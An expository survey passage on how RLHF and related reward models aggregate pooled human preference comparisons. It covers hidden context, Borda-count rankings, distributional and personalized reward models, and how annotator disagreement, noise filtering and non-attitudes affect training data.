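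The rules have some independent support. Cousins and colleagues fitted a model to the choices of one participant in Boerstler and colleagues' first study, without using any stated reasons, and recovered a pattern close to the yes-or-no rule. Going from no dependents to one mattered far more to this person than going from one to two, and years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. But this is one person, and the model predicted their choices only slightly better than a linear one did (78% against 76%).

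People's stated reasons are most useful when their choices alone can't show which of two values they hold. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might mean the patient would take poor care of the new kidney. Others counted it because they held the patient responsible for past behavior. Both groups may make the same choices in a survey that lists only drinks per day. If a doctor then confirms that a patient has fully recovered from alcoholism, the first group no longer has a reason to count the past drinking against the patient, but the second group still does.

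People's reasons can also show whether a rule they follow expresses a value. The participant who considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, gave a moral reason, but others seemed to ignore features to make a hard decision easier. Someone who ignores a second child only to save effort might want an algorithm to count that child, while someone who does so on principle would not.

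Researchers can test such explanations, because a stated rule predicts new choices. A person who considers only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, should give the same answer when the patient's one child becomes three. If the answer changes, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it stays the same over many such pairs, the person probably does use the rule, although the choices still won't show whether they use it on principle or for convenience.

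## Chatbot training on pooled ratings: the context the model never sees

The kidney researchers could repeat a question or ask people for their reasons. Chatbot developers usually have only a large collection of choices from many people, and the model that learns from these choices gets no information about who made each one.

Horter and colleagues adjusted a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn raters' choices into a single score for every answer. Developers then train the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically, but Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in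 *Diffusion Reward Models* that training for general conversation still depends on learned reward models.

One score per answer would be enough if everyone wanted the same thing. When people want different things, the reward model represents a single imagined user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices together. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this a "mythical user".

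### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what this mythical user wants. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. Hidden context includes who the rater is, facts only the rater knows, the instructions the rater followed, and momentary errors. The religious rule in the ready-meal example was also hidden context.

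An answer a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The reward model takes only a as input, so for each pair of answers it can learn at most how often raters prefer one to the other, averaged over the values of z in the data.

### Ranking by average win rate

Their main theorem is that Bradley–Terry learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

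BC(a) = average over answers b of P(a beats b)

The proof depends on the fact that, in the best-fitting model, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all rivals, has to match its actual one. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalize from limited data, so their scores will match this ranking only roughly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO produces the same ranking.

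Borda count can depart from what people want on average even when every majority vote agrees with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of three answers:

| Answer | Value to users | Average value | Average chance of beating the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everybody | 2 | 25% |

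Answer A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. The reward model still scores B highest because B beats C so often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can reject an option that would win every head-to-head vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as favoring broad acceptability over deep support. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries first, although their average reward is the lowest.

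The ranking also depends on which answers the developers compared. If they had left out C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, after estimating how much different groups of respondents valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136 of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't prevent this.

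Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 60% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, although they prefer B. B's average win rate falls from 65% to 35%, C's rises to 55%, and A wins with 60%. The data now show a preference for C over B that most raters don't have.

### When pooling does no harm

In one important case, hidden context doesn't affect the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the differences between each answer's utility in a particular context and its average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. Hurried raters who misjudge every answer by a random amount would meet this condition. Their errors would bring the scores closer together without changing their order.

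This absorption is harmless, as it was for commuters whose dislike of crowding was unrelated to travel time or price. Values are rarely absorbed so harmlessly, because they usually concern some answers more than others. A rater who dislikes flattery will mark down only the flattering answers.

### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

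Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 units from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 unit because it wastes their time. The average effect is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

so the assistant should include it, if the aim is to help users as much as possible on average. But if everybody chooses what is best for them, the information wins only 20% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores an answer with the information lower than one without it, by

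ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39

and the company trains the assistant to leave it out. If the low-income students gained 100 units instead of 10, the average effect would be +19.2, and the learned difference would still be −1.39.

A Bradley–Terry model with this score describes a single kind of user, who mildly prefers to skip the information and picks it by mistake one time in five. The low-income students are a minority with a strong interest in the information, but the model treats their choice as the less common answer to a fairly close question and absorbs what they want into the error term.

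Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences, which can sometimes be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Whether a chatbot should maximize average utility at all is a question about fairness. Shirali and colleagues treat the average as the natural aim but note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. This choice matters little in the student-aid example, because giving poorer students extra weight would only strengthen the case for the information.

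### Why better raters can make it worse

No method of analyzing the comparisons can fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that choose between answers A and B, where A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is +1. In the second, B is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B. Any method that learns from the comparisons alone must give the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

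This proof assumes that people never make random errors, and such errors could reveal how much people care. Shirali and colleagues prove that average utility remains unlearnable from anonymous comparisons even when people choose noisily. Noise can still help, though. This is what happens in the student-aid example if every user follows the Boltzmann formula:

| Users' β | Share of choices for the information | Learned difference in score |
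|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no errors) | 20% | −1.39 |
| 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | +0.11 |

The model includes the information only when users are at their most erratic, which corresponds to a low β. Each person's chance of picking an option then rises almost in proportion to how much they gain from it, so pooling the choices comes close to adding up the gains. When β is high, people with a lot at stake choose correctly nearly every time, so a larger stake hardly changes their choices.

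Gölz and colleagues measured how bad the result can get by dividing the best achievable average utility by what the training method achieves, assuming that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. If every user provides one comparison, then for any method there are populations in which this ratio is about β/2 or more. With β = 10, such a population would get at most about a fifth of the utility it could have had. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. When the chatbot also has to stay close to its original behavior, as it usually does, RLHF's worst ratio grows exponentially with β or has no limit, depending on how the developers choose the pairs of answers to compare. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority vote, keeps the worst ratio at about β/2. An ordinary population may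 do much better than these worst cases.

Shirali and colleagues found a way to recover the average from richer data. In their method, every comparison goes to a panel with one member from each of several equally large groups of users, and the developers keep only unanimous verdicts. In the student-aid example, a panel would have one low-income student and four high-income ones. With β = 1, unanimous verdicts would favor the information by a factor of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The logarithm of that ratio is the panel's combined gain, 10 − 4 = 6, and dividing it by the five members gives the average, 1.2.

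However, only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous. To estimate the odds, the developers would also need some panels that unanimously reject the information, which can happen only if the low-income student rejects it by mistake. At β = 1, the student does so about once in 22,000 choices, so the estimate depends on the Boltzmann formula being accurate for such rare mistakes. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three groups, any direct training method of this type that finds the true optimum must discard every case of disagreement.

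### Estimating a spread of utilities

If comparisons can't reveal the average, they might at least show where hidden context matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices with the formula

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

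where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root does the work of 1/β, so the model in effect has a different β for each pair of answers. A second, categorical version divides the range of utilities into ten levels and estimates a probability for each.

To summarize how much hidden context a dataset contains, they calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

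An r² of 1 means the answers' text explains all the variation in utility, and a lower value means hidden context explains more of it.

They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half, raters were told to pick the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. At first the reward models could predict from the prompt which instruction the raters had followed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. After that, the instruction could no longer be predicted from the prompt.

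| Training data | r², version with mean and spread | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without knowing which instruction applied to which comparison. The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model risk-averse. They scored each answer by its 1st percentile, the utility it would fall below in only 1% of contexts, rather than by its mean. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 scores about −5, so it ranks below one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores about −0.2.

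They tried this on 187 adversarial prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer. The table shows how often each model, trained on the combined data, preferred the harmful answer, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
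| Mean and spread, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version cut the failures from 47 prompts to 25 and lost 2 points of accuracy. The improvement came from the caution, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used the mean. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

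Caution might not help the low-income students. If leaving out the information is worth 0 to everybody, then including it is worth +10 to low-income students and −1 to the rest. The worst outcome of including it is −1, so a cautious model leaves it out. But raters would make the same choices if including it were worth 0 to everybody and leaving it out were worth −10 to low-income students and +1 to the rest. A cautious model would then include it. Comparisons can't show which description is right, because they reveal only differences in value between answers.

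*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone don't determine the zero point or the scale of the means and spreads, although this doesn't affect r². To fix both, the paper adds data on how likely each answer is to exceed two set levels of utility. For example, if an answer's utility is normally distributed, with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

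### What a wide spread means

A wide spread doesn't show whether raters have different values or are careless. The definition of hidden context covers both, and one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples is a person who judges every answer with some random error. The researchers could interpret the drop in r² because they had mixed the two instructions themselves. Even on the helpfulness data alone, the first version attributed 11% of the variation to hidden context, and the model doesn't show how much of that was inattention.

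The shape of the distribution might seem more informative, since two camps should produce two peaks, but a normal distribution has only one. Wang and colleagues therefore built a reward model that, like an image generator, turns random numbers into possible scores step by step. Many such scores together can form a distribution of any shape. On answers that several people had rated, the distributions had more pronounced peaks where people disagreed more.

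But two peaks don't prove that there are two groups of raters with different values. When this model learns from pairwise comparisons, its training target is half a unit above zero for the preferred answer and half a unit below for the rejected one. An answer that wins some comparisons and loses others gets both targets, whether the losses come from a group with other values or from inattentive raters.

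Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can never settle this, and that asking the same person twice can. Here are three explanations for a question on which 20% of answers favor the student-aid information:

| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% always want it and 80% never do | 32% | 0% |
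| Everybody picks it at random one time in five | 32% | 32% |
| 60% never want it, and 40% have no preference and toss a coin | 32% | 20% |

The middle column is the same in every row, so no analysis of single anonymous answers can tell the rows apart. The gap between the two columns measures lasting disagreement. An option to abstain would also reveal the 40% with no preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying hidden types of raters requires rankings of three or more answers. Such a ranking also links several choices by one person.

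Repeated questions would show that a stable fifth of users want the information, but not that they gain ten times as much as the others lose. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that lasting disagreement isn't always a meaningful difference in values. A rater may, for example, consistently prefer longer answers out of habit.

### A β or a set of weights for each annotator

If developers record who made each choice, they can fit part of the model separately for each person. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common way to do this is to give each annotator their own β while keeping one reward function for everyone. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward function and the differences in rationality together.

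This works well if some annotators are less careful than others. In the student-aid example, it makes the problem worse. The best fit gives the high-income majority a high β and a reward function that penalizes the information. The low-income students consistently choose the responses this function scores lower, and since β can't go below 0, each of them gets a β of 0. The model treats them as random choosers and learns nothing from their answers. The choice surveys had the same problem when analysts reported groups with different values as less consistent.

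Another approach gives each person their own weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train one network to produce a set of features for every answer, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_h(answer) = Σᵢ w_hi · φᵢ(answer)

Here φᵢ is feature i, which is the same for everybody, and w_hi is how much person h likes or dislikes it. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. If one feature detects mentions of financial aid, low-income students can have a positive weight on it and everybody else a negative one.

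In the main experiments, simulated users each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Two large language models given the same ten comparisons did no better than chance. Barreto and colleagues also show that more comparisons from a fixed group of raters can't remove all the error. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each rater makes only one. This conflicts with the need to ask the same person twice, so developers may have to collect a smaller set of repeated questions separately.

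Tests with real people have been disappointing. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. The model was fitted to PRISM and Community Alignment, two large datasets that record who made each choice. On Community Alignment, removing the personal parts changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was similar for the 141 people who made at least 200 comparisons each. For new users, estimating personal weights from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

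The method can find personal differences when they are strong enough. On simulated people with planted preferences, a person's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than somebody else's did. Adding two opposing groups to the real PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The researchers also found that an earlier method, LoRe, had seemed to reach about 98% accuracy because of a bug. The software had formatted every rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could recognize the losing answer by its punctuation. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell to about 59%.

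Eldagla and colleagues don't conclude that people in these datasets all want the same thing. On Community Alignment, their model still gets about a third of held-out choices wrong. Some of these choices may be careless, and others may reflect preferences the model can't express, because its features come from a frozen network trained to score answers from pooled preferences.

Even perfect personal models leave open how to combine them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes replacing the hidden Borda count with an open vote. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule chosen by the developers picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, developers can later add jurors by estimating weights for new people on the same features. In tests with simulated jurors from different centuries, changing either the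 jury's makeup or the voting rule could substantially change the result.

With only two candidates, though, all the usual voting rules amount to a majority vote. A jury that mirrors the company's customers would still leave out the student-aid information by 80 votes to 20, because a ranking doesn't show how much a juror cares. The developers could at least see the 20 votes and give that group more seats. They could also skip the vote and use the personal model of whichever student is asking, provided that student has compared enough answers, including some that mentioned aid.

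## Annotator disagreement: error, value difference or no preference

Most public preference datasets can't be used to count votes, because they contain only one label per question, either from a single annotator (rater) or combined from several. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, unless it is plain error. They count a label as an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in the interface. They call the rest human label variation, which comes from ambiguous tasks and from differences between people. But an annotator may also have no preference and pick an answer only because the task requires one. A reward model trained on the labels can't distinguish these cases, so the amount of each in the data matters.

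### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the individual votes behind two datasets of chatbot answers, mostly to real users' prompts. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each annotator judged one answer slightly or significantly better, or called the pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-scored answer as the preferred one.

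A pair counts as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least one annotator considered one answer significantly better and at least one other annotator considered the opposite answer significantly better.

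To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labeled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
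|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt is right | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How to handle a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the chatbot should say it can't do something | 4% | 4% |
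| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most don't come from annotators' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible reason to disagree, but an annotator who simply clicked on the wrong answer would produce the same data. The list has no category for such slips. Its last row covers the chatbot's mistakes, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed and forgiven.

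The percentages therefore show how often people had a reasonable basis for disagreeing. That is still a good reason not to treat every minority vote as noise, since two careful people can easily differ on whether a question about necklaces should get an answer of 53 words or 356.

### Split votes and unanimous votes

Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which makes a three-to-one vote look the same as a four-to-none vote. If they kept every vote and a Bradley–Terry model could fit each pair separately, the three-to-one vote would give a moderate score difference, while the unanimous vote would push the score difference up without limit.

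Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works. They trained some reward models on combined labels and others on all the individual labels, then measured how strongly each model favored one answer on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Even the models trained on individual labels favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

One of the models was trained on combined scores to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two answers narrowed somewhat with disagreement, from 1.57 points when annotators agreed to 1.22 when they were divided, and was 0.86 when most of them called a tie. But when annotators on both sides felt strongly, the gap was 1.34, larger than for divided pairs in general.

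A model that gives each answer one score cannot represent a split among annotators well. It can score the two answers nearly equally, but it would do the same if everyone considered them equally good. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a range of scores, an approach related to distributional preference learning. These models were better at identifying pairs that divided annotators, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

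The same problem affects evaluation. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. A chatbot that asks what an ambiguous request means, or declines a risky one, can then lose points for a choice that annotators disagreed about.

### Estimating a noise rate

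Many researchers start from the opposite assumption, that disagreement is contamination to remove. In May 2026, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how much of it five well-known datasets contain:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Labeled answers | Flagged as possible errors | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
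| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

They flagged labels with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model that didn't train on that example, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. A flag therefore means the label is surprising given the others. Labels given by mistake are often surprising, and so are labels from people with unusual values.

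In the student-aid example, 20 of every 100 choices favor mentioning the Pell Grant. A model given only the text will predict that answers with this information lose. Its predictions will contradict the 20 labels in favor, which come from the low-income students. The table shows how the learned score changes if developers then treat those labels as errors.

| What developers do with the 20 labels | Labels for and against | Learned difference in score |
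|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 20 and 80 | −1.39 |
| Halve their weight | 10 and 80 | −2.08 |
| Flip half of them | 10 and 90 | −2.20 |
| Drop all of them | 0 and 80 | Falls without limit |

Ordinary training at least leaves a trace of the students' preference in the error term. Filtering removes the trace as well.

Correcting the formula for an assumed error rate can have the same effect. If a share p of people really want the information and everybody picks the wrong answer with probability ε, the share of choices in favor will be

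p · (1 − ε) + (1 − p) · ε

An analyst who observes 20% will conclude that only 12.5% want the information if they assume ε = 0.1, and that nobody does if they assume ε = 0.2.

The high estimate for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, is also suspect because some annotators picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A model that has mostly learned from one instruction can flag a label that correctly follows the other as an error. HH-RLHF also records only which of two answers won, while Pan and colleagues treat each answer separately, so a good answer that lost to a better one might look mislabeled. For SHP, a rate near 50% is roughly what one would expect if the labels were random or if the model couldn't predict them, so it doesn't show that almost half the annotators misreported what they liked.

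Pan and colleagues' definition of noise rules out legitimate disagreement between annotators. They assume that every answer has one true score, which depends only on the text of the prompt and the answer, and they count any other label as noise. The causes they list include fatigue, inattention and "subjective bias".

### Dropping labels that disagree with their neighbors

Their own method doesn't assume that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. It looks for labels that conflict with those on similar texts, using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. The cost of matching label i with the model's prediction for text j is

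Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are lists of numbers that represent the two texts, so the first term is small when the texts are similar. The second term measures how far the prediction r̂ⱼ is from the label rᵢ. Both terms can be small if the label agrees with the predictions for similar texts, but if it contradicts them, the method must match it with a dissimilar text or a prediction that doesn't fit, which makes at least one term large.

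Standard optimal transport has to match every label. Pan and colleagues let the method leave out a share of the labels equal to Cleanlab's noise estimate, and the reward model learns only from the rest.

To test the method, they took the three datasets with the lowest noise estimates, treated the existing labels as correct, and flipped some of the labels in the training data but not in the test data. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the mean squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (to 0.057). No other method they tried had a lower squared error on any of the three datasets. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward models also scored slightly higher on safety tests.

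This is good evidence that the method removes errors when the suspicious labels really are wrong, as they were here because the researchers had flipped them. The experiment didn't include a group of annotators who consistently wanted something else. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on correct labels being more consistent with the labels on similar texts than incorrect ones are, and that systematic errors might pass as correct. The same assumption may lead the method to discard a small group's honest labels, because they will conflict with most labels on similar texts.

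*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (February 2026) defines error much more narrowly. It labels each answer good, normal or bad, and removes a pair as logically inconsistent if the preferred answer has a lower label than the rejected one. This removed fewer than 0.1% of its samples. It treats other variation as legitimate, such as when one annotator labels the two answers good and normal and another labels them good and bad. Its reward model can represent such differences because it gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9.

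The filter removes too little to do much harm to a minority, but the contradictions it removes may be between two judges rather than within one person's judgment. For general-purpose data, the quality labels came from the language model GPT-4o, with human corrections on tasks such as mathematics, so a removed pair may only show that GPT-4o disagreed with whoever chose the answer.

The paper also uses a narrow notion of disagreement. Annotators may differ on how much better an answer is, but they have to prefer the same one. This excludes the low-income students, who want the opposite of what most users want, and the 39% of MultiPref pairs on which Zhang and colleagues found annotators divided.

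### Where offensive becomes hateful

A majority vote also discards the minority's labels, but nobody has to call them errors. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the effects of majority voting in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 online posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts.

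Annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. They all thought these posts were harmful but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of posts labeled offensive, 50.5% of those labeled hate speech and 35.5% of those labeled normal.

The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words that justified their label, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether those who disagreed had misread the post. The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Careless reading doesn't explain the disagreements well. When two annotators chose different labels for a post on the boundary, the overlap averaged 0.586, about the same as for annotators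 who chose the same label (0.568), and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

The researchers then trained three classifiers. One learned from the majority label, and another from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to classify each post. All three were right on 80% to 83% of the unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% of the divided ones.

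Part of that drop is unavoidable. When annotators split two to one, one of the three picked at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. When the majority-trained classifier got a boundary post wrong, it gave its answer a probability of 71% on average, compared with 50% for the classifier with separate outputs. A moderation system trained on majority votes may therefore report high confidence on posts that people disagree about.

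Muhumuza and colleagues admit that three annotators per post aren't enough to separate different thresholds from mistakes. As with the student-aid votes, the splits would look the same whether a fifth of annotators had a stricter threshold or all of them shared one threshold but picked the wrong label one time in five. The highlighted words make misreading less likely, but some annotators may still have read the post carefully and had no settled view on where offensiveness becomes hatred.

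### Answers without a preference

Preserving all disagreement would be a mistake too if many annotators have no settled view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

Their argument draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave answers that were hardly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that the wording of the question affects the result. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality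 rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds and recommend a different response to each:

| Kind of rating | What happened | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
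| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes determined the answer | Learn from it, and preserve differences between people |

One study examined the PRISM dataset, where some annotators had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The study classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled yet.

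One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers called the second case a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores had changed. The classification also depended on their judgment of whether anyone could care about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but an annotator might have scored a greeting low on one occasion because another chatbot's reply was friendlier. The score would then have changed because of hidden context, not because the annotator had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude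 and a very unstable preference can produce the same ratings.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

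Such inconsistency would matter little if it averaged out, but in PluriHarms it didn't. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

This filter could also remove values. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who considers many prompts moderately harmful. This may partly explain the link between inconsistency and leniency, and if so, the filter would favor people with strict views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve reward models.

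They also consider the objection that existing models can already handle inconsistency. If someone picks answer A three times out of four, the Boltzmann formula treats this as a weak preference for A, which may be accurate. They agree that this is often the right way to model constructed preferences. But the formula doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or who responds to the wording or to which answer came first. Random choices would only pull the two answers' scores together, but a habit of picking the first answer could change which one scores higher.

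### Data that can tell the explanations apart

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. Researchers can ask an annotator the same question again later, ask it in different words, reverse the order of the answers, or ask several questions that involve the same value. Adding a request for reasons and the option to call a tie gives a fairly good set of clues:

| What researchers collect | If the choice was a mistake | If it reflects a different value | If there was no preference |
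|---|---|---|---|
| The same question later | The annotator usually changes the answer | The answer stays the same | The answer changes about half the time |
| New wording or reversed order | The annotator usually changes the answer | The answer stays the same | The answer may follow the wording or order |
| Other questions about the same value | The choice doesn't fit the others | The choices fit together | The choices show no pattern |
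| A reason | The annotator withdraws the choice, or the reason doesn't match it | The reason matches the choice | The reason is vague or changes |
| The option to call a tie | The annotator rarely uses it | The annotator rarely uses it | The annotator often uses it |

Ten repeated questions are enough to recognize an annotator who always guesses, because someone who tosses a coin every time will give matching answers to at least nine of them only about 1% of the time. Repetition reveals much less about any single question, since two coin tosses match half the time. Developers would therefore learn more about which annotators and which types of question to trust than about individual labels.

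Researchers can run some of the other checks on existing data if they know which annotator gave each label. Xu and colleagues call for developers to release this information, along with details of the annotators' backgrounds. HelpSteer2, for example, was first released with only average scores and without the pairs that had the most disagreement. A later update included the individual ratings.

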